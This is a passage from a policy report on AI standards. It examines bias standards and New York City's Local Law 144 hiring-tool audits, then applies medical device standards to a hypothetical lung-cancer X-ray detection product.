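An assessor can count how many men and women a hiring tool selects, which makes bias look easier to standardise than transparency, but someone still has to decide which figures to compare and how large a difference to accept. The ISO, IEC and IEEE standards on bias leave those decisions largely to the organisation that uses them. New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Its rules specify how to calculate the difference but don't set a maximum.

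### What the standards on bias require

ISO/IEC's Technical Report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some people, groups or objects compared with others. By this definition a hiring tool has to be biased, since it should favour people who can do the job. A tool that rejected everyone would be unbiased, but qualified applicants would still call it unfair. ISO and IEC treat fairness as a separate concept and leave it undefined because ideas of what is fair vary between cultures, generations and political opinions.

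The document sorts the sources of unwanted bias into three groups. A tool that ranks CVs could suffer from all of them:

- **Human cognitive bias.** A recruiter may trust the tool's ranking even when other evidence contradicts it.
- **Data bias.** If a company mostly hired men in the past, a model trained on its records can learn to prefer men.
- **Engineering decisions.** If a developer makes the model reward years of unbroken service, it will mark down people who took time off to care for relatives.

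Deleting each applicant's sex from the data may not help, because a title such as "Mrs" or a previous occupation can reveal it.

The document also describes several measures of fairness. In the definitions below, a "suitable" applicant is one who would do the job well. Under demographic parity, the tool selects the same share of each group. Under equality of opportunity, it selects the same share of each group's suitable applicants, and under predictive equality, the same share of each group's unsuitable applicants. A tool that meets both equality of opportunity and predictive equality satisfies "equalized odds". An organisation can choose its measures, justify them and fix an allowable margin, or "delta", before it tests the system. ISO/IEC TR 24027 does not suggest a value for delta.

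BSI's algorithm auditing service uses this document, so any pass mark has to come from the client, the law or BSI. A buyer who sees a favourable result should therefore ask which measure BSI used, what the pass mark was and who chose it.

ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (published October 2024), goes further because it contains requirements. Under the final draft from June 2024, an organisation must set its tolerances before it evaluates the system, justify them in writing and make them testable. It must then compare how well the system works for different groups, using data not used in training, and explain any differences to the people concerned.

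An assessor could check all of this at a retailer that ranks CVs. But one retailer might tolerate a gap of two percentage points between men and women and another a gap of 20, and both could conform if each justified its choice.

IEEE 7003, published in January 2025, is a process standard. It includes criteria for choosing validation data and guidelines on communicating the limits within which developers have validated an algorithm (IEEE, 2025). Its central document is a "bias profile", which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as a record of everything the organisation considered about bias over the system's life. The profile of a CV tool might show, for example, that the supplier had tested it only on applicants for office jobs. A retailer hiring warehouse staff would find that useful, but the profile would not establish how much bias is acceptable.

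Standards can contain thresholds. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes a fairness standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) that includes a step for setting them.

| Document | What it provides | Limit on differences between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Sources and measures of bias | None; the organisation can set its own |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Requirements for testing and treating bias | The organisation must set and justify its own |
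| IEEE 7003 | A process built around a bias profile | None in the published scope |
| TEC's fairness standard | A risk questionnaire, thresholds and tests | Thresholds are part of the procedure |

### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

Employers in the United States already had a rough limit for hiring, which depends on two figures. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance at a given stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

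Suppose a retailer's CV tool selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women for interview. The selection rates are 60/200 = 0.30 and 30/150 = 0.20, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67.

Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The retailer would have had to select 36 women instead of 30 to reach 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.67 is a reason to investigate, but neither that ratio nor a higher one such as 0.85 establishes whether the retailer broke the law.

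Federal agencies have also become less likely to investigate. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, but applicants can still sue.

The ratio can mislead in small samples. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 men and 3 of 15 women, the ratio would also be 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.89. The ratio can also look reassuring when most people pass. If a tool passes 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, yet the tool rejects women four times as often as men.

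### Why a standard cannot require every measure

A committee might try to avoid choosing between measures of fairness by requiring a tool to satisfy all of them. For a tool that makes mistakes, this is usually impossible. Four quantities show why:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who are suitable.
- **PPV**, the precision, is the share of selected applicants who are suitable.
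- **FNR**, the miss rate, is the share of suitable applicants the tool rejects.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants it selects.

In a group of N applicants, pN are suitable, and the tool selects pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every suitable person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. Multiplying these gives the number of unsuitable people selected, and dividing by all the unsuitable applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

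FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates have to differ. The table applies the formula to a tool with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 500 (p = 0.5) | 200 (p = 0.2) |
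| Suitable applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Miss rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The tool selects the same share of suitable applicants from both groups, and the applicants it selects are equally likely to be suitable whichever group they come from. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. Group B's impact ratio is 0.40, far below four-fifths.

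If the developer reduces group A's false positive rate to 0.05 without changing its miss rate, the tool selects 400 suitable and 25 unsuitable people from group A. This removes the difference in false positive rates but creates one in precision, which rises to 0.94 for group A and stays at 0.80 for group B.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool never selects an unsuitable person. It is small if the base rates are close. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the false positive rates would be 0.20 and 0.16, a difference that a reasonable delta might allow.

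The choice of which measure to prioritise depends on how mistakes affect people. In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable person who gets an interview. For a lender whose model flags likely defaulters, it is someone who is refused a loan they would have repaid. A supplier that used one method for both, as the UK government hoped in its white paper, could calculate the same figures but might have to prioritise different ones. This is a good reason for an international committee not to impose a single measure. A legislature that knows what kind of decision it is regulating can more easily choose one.

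Employers also rarely know the base rates. They never see how rejected applicants would have performed, and managers' ratings of the people they hired may be biased. The impact ratio avoids this problem because it only requires counting who applied and who advanced. But it doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people, and a tool that picked CVs at random from a large pool would probably score close to 1.

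### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* uses the impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. The law covers hiring and promotion for jobs in the city and for remote jobs associated with an office there, according to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*.

Employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The method depends on the tool:

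- If the tool selects or classifies applicants, the auditor compares selection rates.
- If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

Ratios calculated separately for sex and race can miss disparities between combinations of the two. Suppose a tool considers 100 people in each of four groups and selects 20 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 20 Black women. It has selected 60 of the 200 applicants of each sex and 60 of the 200 of each race, so the separate ratios are all 1. But Black women's selection rate is half that of white women.

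The employer must publish a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, which characteristics the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative process. It does not have to grant the request unless another law requires it.

The retailer with a ratio of 0.67 could publish that figure and keep using its tool, because Local Law 144 doesn't require it to explain or reduce the difference. Other discrimination laws still apply. The theory behind the law is that applicants will avoid employers with poor results and employers will want better tools.

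Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also leave auditors much discretion over how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. These steps are therefore less uniform across audits than the calculation.

### How many employers published audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested how the law worked for job seekers about four months after it took effect. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for an audit and a notice to applicants.

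The researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, since the students did not apply for jobs and would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. But job seekers get little use from a document that a trained student can't find in half an hour.

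More audits appeared later. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city does not appear to keep a public collection of them, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

The published figures were mostly favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, took part in a companion study that interviewed people who work in the audit industry. Wright and colleagues report that these interviewees, however, thought many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined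 to publish the audit.

These interviews are weaker evidence than a random sample of tools would be. Auditors may remember their worst cases best, and they benefit if people think bias is common. But the auditors describe what employers left out, which the published audits cannot show. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down, for unknown reasons.

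### What a good ratio can hide

Even an honest audit that follows the rules can miss important differences. Suppose, for example, that 500 men and 500 women apply to the retailer, and 250 of each score above the median. Under the median rule for scoring tools, the published impact ratio is 1. But if the retailer interviews only the top 50 scorers, and these are 40 men and 10 women, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

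Missing information can have a similar effect, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose an audit covers 200 men, of whom the tool selected 60, and 150 women, of whom it selected 40. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.89. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected ten of them. If all 100 were women, the true rate for women would be 50/250 = 0.20 and the ratio would fall to 0.67. This is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data.

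The rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sound because one or two selections can completely change a small group's ratio. However, Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of the impact ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups, so these groups learned nothing from the audits.

Employers that use the same tool can pool their data to get larger samples, but pooling can hide disparities at individual employers. If the tool selects 40% of women and 20% of men at one employer, and the reverse at another with equal numbers of applicants, the combined ratio is 1 even though the ratio at each employer is 0.5.

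Local Law 144 audits also do not cover age, disability or pregnancy, so they would not check for software that automatically rejects older applicants. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over such software.

Some companies that carry out the audits acknowledge such problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability, demographic inclusiveness and the choice of metrics among the challenges they faced. Their firm, Eticas, sells audits that go beyond the legal minimum, so it has an interest in pointing out these problems, but the examples above don't rely on its claims.

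A city could fix several of these faults by changing the calculation. Auditors could use the employer's real cut-off instead of the median, report results for each employer alongside the pooled ones, and show how much missing data could change the ratio. These changes would not help applicants whose employers publish no audit.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

It is hard to tell how many of the missing audits break the law. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer uses its score, ranking or similar output in one of three ways:

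- it relies on the output alone;
- it gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- it lets the output overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions.

Two retailers could therefore use the same CV tool and have different duties. A retailer that gives the tool's score more weight than anything else needs an audit, but one that gives the score and the interview equal weight doesn't. Applicants can't see these weights and have no formal procedure for challenging the employer's view.

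Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this result, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer outside that count published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

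The number of employers that should have published an audit is unknown and could be much smaller than 391, so the 18 audits from 391 employers do not show a compliance rate of 5%.

The definition may also miss newer tools. It covers tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag or ranking. It might exclude a language model that writes a paragraph about each candidate, although a lukewarm paragraph could influence a recruiter as much as a low score.

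Another limit is that the law binds the employer and not the supplier, which may be outside the city's jurisdiction. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the supplier's training data or the model's inner workings. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without these, but would struggle to find out why it was low.

Wright and colleagues recommend defining covered tools by their purpose, so that any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit. This would stop employers from avoiding the law by changing how they describe their decisions. It would also require audits of some tools that recruiters barely use. The cost of these audits seems acceptable for a large employer, since the basic calculation is simple, but a small business might reasonably object to paying for one every year.

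### Enforcement up to 2026

Employers that pay for an audit of a covered tool and then keep it private probably do so because publishing it can be riskier than breaking the law, not because the law's scope is unclear. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost more, and a published ratio of 0.67 would help the plaintiffs.

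Wright and colleagues suggest a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, even if somewhat arbitrary. The retailer would then have to change or abandon its tool instead of just disclosing the problem. But a minimum would also give employers another reason to hide bad results, or to look for an auditor who will report 0.81, much as auditors in Gujarat reported pollution just inside the legal limit. A minimum would work better if auditors had to send every result to the city, even those the employer would rather not publish.

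The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, which works best when victims can recognise them. A rejected applicant often doesn't know that software ranked their CV, let alone whether its score outweighed the other criteria. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) when they published their study.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of DCWP's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary reproduced by the blog 100 Percent Bronx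 (2025).

The Comptroller's staff also checked DCWP's judgement by reviewing 32 companies. They found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that DCWP had missed, while DCWP had found only one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may be lawful, given how much the law leaves employers to decide. But the gap suggests that DCWP was missing problems an outsider could see, and that a clearer definition alone would not have been enough.

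DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In early 2026, lawyers were advising employers to expect stricter enforcement. It is too early to call this an improvement in practice. A second review of a similar group of companies would be a better test, especially if it included employers that had posted nothing.

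The law has changed some employers' behaviour despite weak enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided these tools altogether, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether applicants benefited. If the retailer replaces its CV tool with human recruiters, they may select women at a higher or lower rate, and Local Law 144 does not require anyone to measure that rate.

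## Medical AI: general and sector standards applied to one product

New York employers can keep using a hiring tool whatever its audit shows, but makers of medical devices must show that a device meets legal safety requirements before they sell it. They have long used technical standards to do this, so the UK's three layers should have their best chance of working in medicine.

The UK government used healthcare to show how a supplier could combine standards, adding ISO/IEC TR 5469 on safety and BS 30440 on healthcare AI to the general ones.

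Suppose a British company makes software that examines chest X-rays and flags those that may show lung cancer. A radiologist still reads every X-ray but reads the flagged ones first. The company wants to sell the software to the NHS and to American hospitals.

It would probably start with medicine's own standards for quality, risk and software, which are older than the general AI standards. The table shows what each standard would add.

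| Standard | What the company does | Evidence that results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 13485 | Runs a quality system for medical devices | A certificate and audit reports about the company |
| ISO 14971 | Finds, limits and monitors risks to patients | A file on the product's known risks |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | Uses guidance on the hazards of machine learning | A more complete risk file |
| IEC 62304 | Plans, tests and maintains the software | Test records and a version history |
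| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Considers techniques for AI in safety functions | None that an auditor can certify |
| BS 30440 | Documents the product's benefit, performance and fairness | A certificate for the product |

### Quality systems and software records

ISO 13485 requires the company to control how it designs the product, check its suppliers, investigate complaints and correct the causes of failures. If a hospital reports that the software missed a large tumour, an auditor should be able to find the complaint, the investigation and any correction. But the certificate covers the company, as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, and the auditor does not have to run the software on any X-rays. PIP, the maker of the fraudulent breast implants, also had an approved quality system.

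IEC 62304 covers the work on the software itself. The company plans the development, writes requirements, designs the architecture, tests the parts and then the whole, and releases the result. After that it must analyse problems, control changes and keep track of versions. If a patient's tumour turns out to have been visible on an old X-ray, the company should be able to identify which version of the software examined that X-ray.

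How much of this the company has to do depends on the software's safety class. Class A is for software that cannot cause injury, class B for software that could cause a minor injury, and class C for software that could cause death or serious injury. To choose a class, the company has to assume the software will fail. A missed cancer can kill, which points to class C. The standard allows the company to consider safeguards outside the software, so it might argue for a lower class because a radiologist reads every X-ray. That argument gets weaker if radiologists come to rely on the software's flags.

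IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2006), suits machine learning poorly. It requires developers to divide software into units and design the critical ones in detail, but training sets the millions of parameters in a neural network. The company can document the code that trains and runs the network, but this does little to explain why the network flags one shadow and ignores another. The standard's scope also excludes validation and final release of the device, so a company can conform without showing that its software helps find cancer.

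The records may not describe the real work either. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, says that even some large corporations write two versions of their software requirements, one for auditors and one for developers. Researchers found the same gap between certificate and practice at companies with ISO 14001 certificates. An auditor could avoid being misled by asking a developer to open the requirements they are currently working from.

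### One risk, from hazard to residual risk

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. As ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) sets out, the standard gives manufacturers a process for identifying hazards, estimating and controlling the risks, and monitoring whether the controls work. It requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

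The software might fail to flag a cancer. The missing flag is the hazard. It leads to a hazardous situation if the radiologist, reassured by the software, reports the X-ray as normal. The harm is that the cancer spreads before anyone treats it. The company puts this harm in its highest severity category because the patient could die.

MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* divides the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 X-rays show a cancer, the software flags 900 of them, and radiologists catch 60 of the other 100, leaving 40 missed. If the delayed diagnosis seriously harms one in four of those 40 patients, ten patients are seriously harmed per 100,000 X-rays.

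The company has set its limit at five per 100,000, so it must reduce the risk. ISO 14971 tells manufacturers to try safer design first, then protective measures, then information for users. The company does all three:

- It lowers the threshold for a flag, so the software catches 950 cancers instead of 900.
- It removes a green "clear" label from unflagged X-rays and stops the system from leaving them at the back of the queue indefinitely.
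- It warns users in the instructions and in training that the software is poor at finding tumours behind the heart.

| Per 100,000 X-rays | Before controls | After controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers present | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cancers the software does not flag | 100 | 50 |
| Unflagged cancers the radiologist also misses | 40 | 16 |
| Patients seriously harmed | 10 | 4 |

The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls, is four per 100,000. This is within the company's limit, but the company still has to check whether the controls have created new risks. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, so more healthy people will have unnecessary CT scans.

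The company must also consider all the remaining risks together. According to SAI Global's *Understanding the Medical Device Risk Management Standard ISO 14971:2019*, the purpose is to make sure that several small risks do not add up to a large one. The company then weighs these risks against the benefits. If radiologists miss 200 of the 1,000 cancers without the software and 80 with it, patients as a group are much better off. A few will still be worse off, because the software reassured a radiologist who would otherwise have spotted their cancer.

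These figures are less certain than they look. Suppose the company tested the final version on X-rays from 200 people with cancer, and the software flagged 190. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 91% to 97%. At 91%, the software would miss 90 cancers instead of 50, and about seven patients per 100,000 would be seriously harmed, which is above the limit. The company would need to test the software on more than 1,000 cancers to be reasonably sure of staying below the limit. ISO 14971 does not specify how many to test.

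The share of unflagged cancers that radiologists miss is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how radiologists behave when they are tired and busy and have used the software for months. A laboratory study with volunteers may underestimate it, so the standard's last step, monitoring after release, is especially important for this product.

### What machine learning adds to the risk file

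ISO 14971 applies to syringes as well as software, so it does not list the ways machine learning can go wrong. BSI and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, wrote BS/AAMI 34971 as a supplement, with examples of machine learning hazards and suggested ways to reduce them. BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) stresses that the supplement leaves the ISO 14971 risk management process unchanged.

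BSI and AAMI hoped their text would become the basis of international guidance, and it largely has. In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which covers the same subject (ISO, 2026). In the final draft, ISO acknowledges AAMI's version as valuable input (ISO, 2026).

The draft advises companies to set the criteria for accepting a model at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence the choice. If the X-ray company saw a detection rate of 91% and then chose 90% as its pass mark, the test would prove very little. The draft also requires separate training and test data, and recommends a team that includes specialists in machine learning, IT, software validation, usability and the clinical workflow.

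Including clinical staff helps catch problems in the data that engineers might miss. For example, a hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image. A network trained on that hospital's X-rays could learn to treat the mark as a sign of cancer. It would then do well on test images from the same hospital and badly elsewhere. A radiographer would probably know what the mark meant, even if an engineer did not notice it.

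Neither document sets a limit on any risk. ISO/TS 24971-2 also does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. If the company added a feature that drafted the radiologist's report, ISO 14971 would still apply, but the company would have to manage that feature's risks without guidance from ISO/TS 24971-2.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system working correctly when needed. It explains that AI is hard to verify because developers often have no complete specification in advance, tests cover only some of the possible situations, and conditions drift over time. All three problems apply to the X-ray software. For example, nobody can write a specification that describes what every lung cancer looks like.

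One of its suggestions is to supervise the AI with a function that keeps the system within safe limits. The company could add a conventional program that recognises blurred images and X-rays of children and sends them to the radiologist without an AI result. The advice is useful, but the document is a Technical Report, so nobody can conform to it.

A successor in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should change that. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes a first part that sets requirements to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. The third part, on examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The X-ray company may not gain much from the successor either, because functional safety standards are mainly for machines that act on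 the physical world, such as industrial robots and cars.

### BS 30440 and evidence about the product

BS 30440 deals more directly with whether the product works. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard and was written by people who worked on it. The standard has 18 criteria across five phases: inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. The developer documents its evidence for each criterion, and an external auditor evaluates it. The criteria cover clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into care, results for different groups of patients, and carbon emissions.

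For the X-ray software, this evidence could include a study of whether patients with cancer are diagnosed sooner, a comparison of detection rates for men and women, and a plan for noticing when a hospital's new scanner makes the software less accurate. A hospital would learn far more from these than from an ISO 13485 certificate.

But the auditor works from the developer's evidence. Sujan and colleagues describe no independent rerun of the tests, and their overview gives no minimum detection rate. What counts as "sufficient" performance could therefore depend a good deal on the auditor. A hospital that wants to rely on the certificate should ask to see the validation study behind it.

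BS 30440 also covers healthcare AI that medical device law leaves out, such as software that plans bed use. It assumes that the supplier knows, or can find out, how the model was designed. A supplier that builds on someone else's language model may not be able to find this out, and would then have to add safeguards around the model that the standard does not yet describe.

Certification is voluntary. Its main support comes from buyers, since BSI's *BS 30440:2023* (2023) points out that healthcare organisations can require it in procurement.

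### How regulators give the standards force

In Great Britain, the government can "designate" a standard by publishing its reference in a formal notice (UK government, *Designated standards*). Designation gives manufacturers much the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard in the EU. According to BSI's *UK lists of designated standards for medical devices published*, the EU presumption also covers quality systems and risk management.

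The Department of Health and Social Care's *Notice of Publication 0129/26* (2026) contains the current list of designated standards for medical devices, dated January 2026, which includes ISO 13485, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304. The government does not appear to have designated BS 30440. In September 2025, the MHRA, which is part of the department, surveyed manufacturers and others about its priorities for designation.

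The X-ray company can therefore get a legal presumption from three standards that govern how it works, but not from the one that calls for evidence of clinical benefit. The law still requires the company to show that the device performs as intended, but there is no designated standard for validating AI.

Designation can also lag behind practice. The notice lists IEC 62304 only in its 2006 edition, with a warning that that edition may not cover all the legal requirements. The Johner Institute regards the amended version from 2015 as the state of the art. The IEC withdrew an earlier attempt at a second edition around the start of 2022. A new draft in 2025 drew just under 1,500 comments, and the Johner Institute thinks the second edition may not appear until 2029.

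The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, can recognise a standard. Companies can then choose to cite their conformity to it in an application for approval. AAMI (2023) reported that the 2022 forerunner of BS/AAMI 34971 was the first guidance on AI that the FDA had recognised.

The FDA can also make a standard binding by writing it into its regulations. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the American rules on quality systems for devices have incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 by reference since 2 February 2026. If the standard and American law conflict, the law prevails. The FDA still carries out its own inspections, using a new procedure that also took effect on 2 February, and an ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a company from them.

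### Updating the model after approval

Approval applies to a particular version of the software, but the company will want to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners and as errors are found. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. If the company retrained the software every three months, it could have to submit up to four applications a year.

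The FDA handles changes to AI medical devices through the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022 and the FDA explained in final guidance on AI in December 2024. The company submits the plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

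The X-ray company might get permission to retrain the model on images from new scanners, as long as each version flags at least 95% of the cancers in a fixed test set and does not raise the rate of false alarms by more than a set amount. It could not use the same plan to make the model detect tuberculosis, because that would change what the product is for. The approach is promising for assurance because the company commits to a pass mark before it has the result. However, a company that tests many versions on the same images may eventually find one that passes by luck. It can reduce this risk by adding test images that its developers have never seen.

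British practice is less settled. A manufacturer whose device needs third-party approval must tell its approved body, the UK's counterpart of a notified body, about substantial changes. In October 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans. These principles help companies write a good plan, but following them does not by itself allow a company to skip a legally required review.

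Following the medical standards produces the records needed for either route. IEC 62304 requires the company to analyse and control each change, and ISO 14971 requires it to reconsider the risks. BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2* says that the new ISO guidance addresses retraining and "model drift", the decline in performance that can occur when patients or equipment change.

### How well companies have validated approved products

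Despite the many standards and a regulator, the public record does not show thorough clinical evidence for every approved product. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the FDA's published summaries for 903 devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The summaries reported clinical performance studies for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for another 218 (24%).

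The studies also varied in quality. Of the 505 devices, 41 had a prospective study, which collects new patient data instead of using old records, and 12 had a randomised trial. Only 145 had data by sex and 117 by age group. A hospital with many elderly patients could rarely tell from these summaries whether a product worked for those patients.

The FDA sees more evidence than it publishes, so a study missing from a public summary may still have been done, but buyers can judge only what is public. Some products also need less evidence. For example, a tool that measures the width of the heart is easier to check than one that looks for cancer.

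The share of radiology AI products on the European market with peer-reviewed evidence has grown. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), Antonissen and colleagues found such evidence for 114 of 173 products (66%), compared with 36 of 100 in a similar 2020 survey. However, a published paper can still be a small study of accuracy on old images, which does not show that patients do better.

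*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can have causes unrelated to AI, such as a faulty display, but the early recalls suggest that some problems could have been found before the devices went on sale.

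In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, assessed 14 pieces of software very like the product in this example. They analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer. NICE recommended more research on their use for patients referred by their GPs. It was assessing whether the NHS and its patients would benefit, which regulatory approval had evidently not established.

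### Duplicate files and conflicting definitions

If an NHS buyer also asked the X-ray company for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the company would have two management systems, each with internal audits, management reviews and a procedure for correcting failures. It could combine them, but this would be awkward because the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 keeps an older layout instead of the shared clause numbers that let a company extend an ISO/IEC 27001 system to AI. The company might also need two certifiers, or one accredited for both standards.

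The standards also define risk differently. ISO's draft guidance notes that the general AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which suits an organisation's own planning, whereas ISO 14971 defines it in terms of harm. Losing an NHS contract is a risk under the first definition but not the second. A missed cancer is a risk under both, but the company might rank it differently in each file.

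This can lead to contradictory advice. In the worked example, lowering the threshold reduced the risk of missed cancers but increased false alarms. If one of the company's objectives under ISO/IEC 42001 is to save radiologists time, this change makes that harder. The company needs a rule for such cases, and the rule should put the limit on harm to patients first, because the company's legal permission to sell the device depends on safety.

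The missed cancer could also appear in several other files. The NHS clinical safety standards for health IT, DCB 0129 for suppliers and DCB 0160 for the organisations that use their products, require their own hazard records. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that BS 30440 overlaps with these standards and with device law. If a hospital later finds that radiologists miss half of the unflagged cancers instead of a third, the company has to correct the figure in every file. An auditor who sees only one file could easily read an out-of-date estimate.

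Some of this duplication is avoidable. ASN's *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* notes that a company can meet some requirements of ISO 13485 by applying ISO 14971. The FDA removed another overlap by adopting ISO 13485, since companies that sold in several countries had previously followed the FDA's own quality rules as well. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quoted the FDA's head of devices as saying the aim was to streamline what manufacturers must do for multiple regulators. Industry wants more of this, and DIGITALEUROPE's *AI in healthcare policy paper* (2026) welcomed the European Commission's plans to simplify its device rules.

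Copying the same estimate into four files only adds work, but overlap between standards has some value when different people do the checking. For example, a hospital that keeps its own hazard log under DCB 0160 may notice that its night staff rely on the software more than the manufacturer assumed.

### Safety arguments for road vehicles

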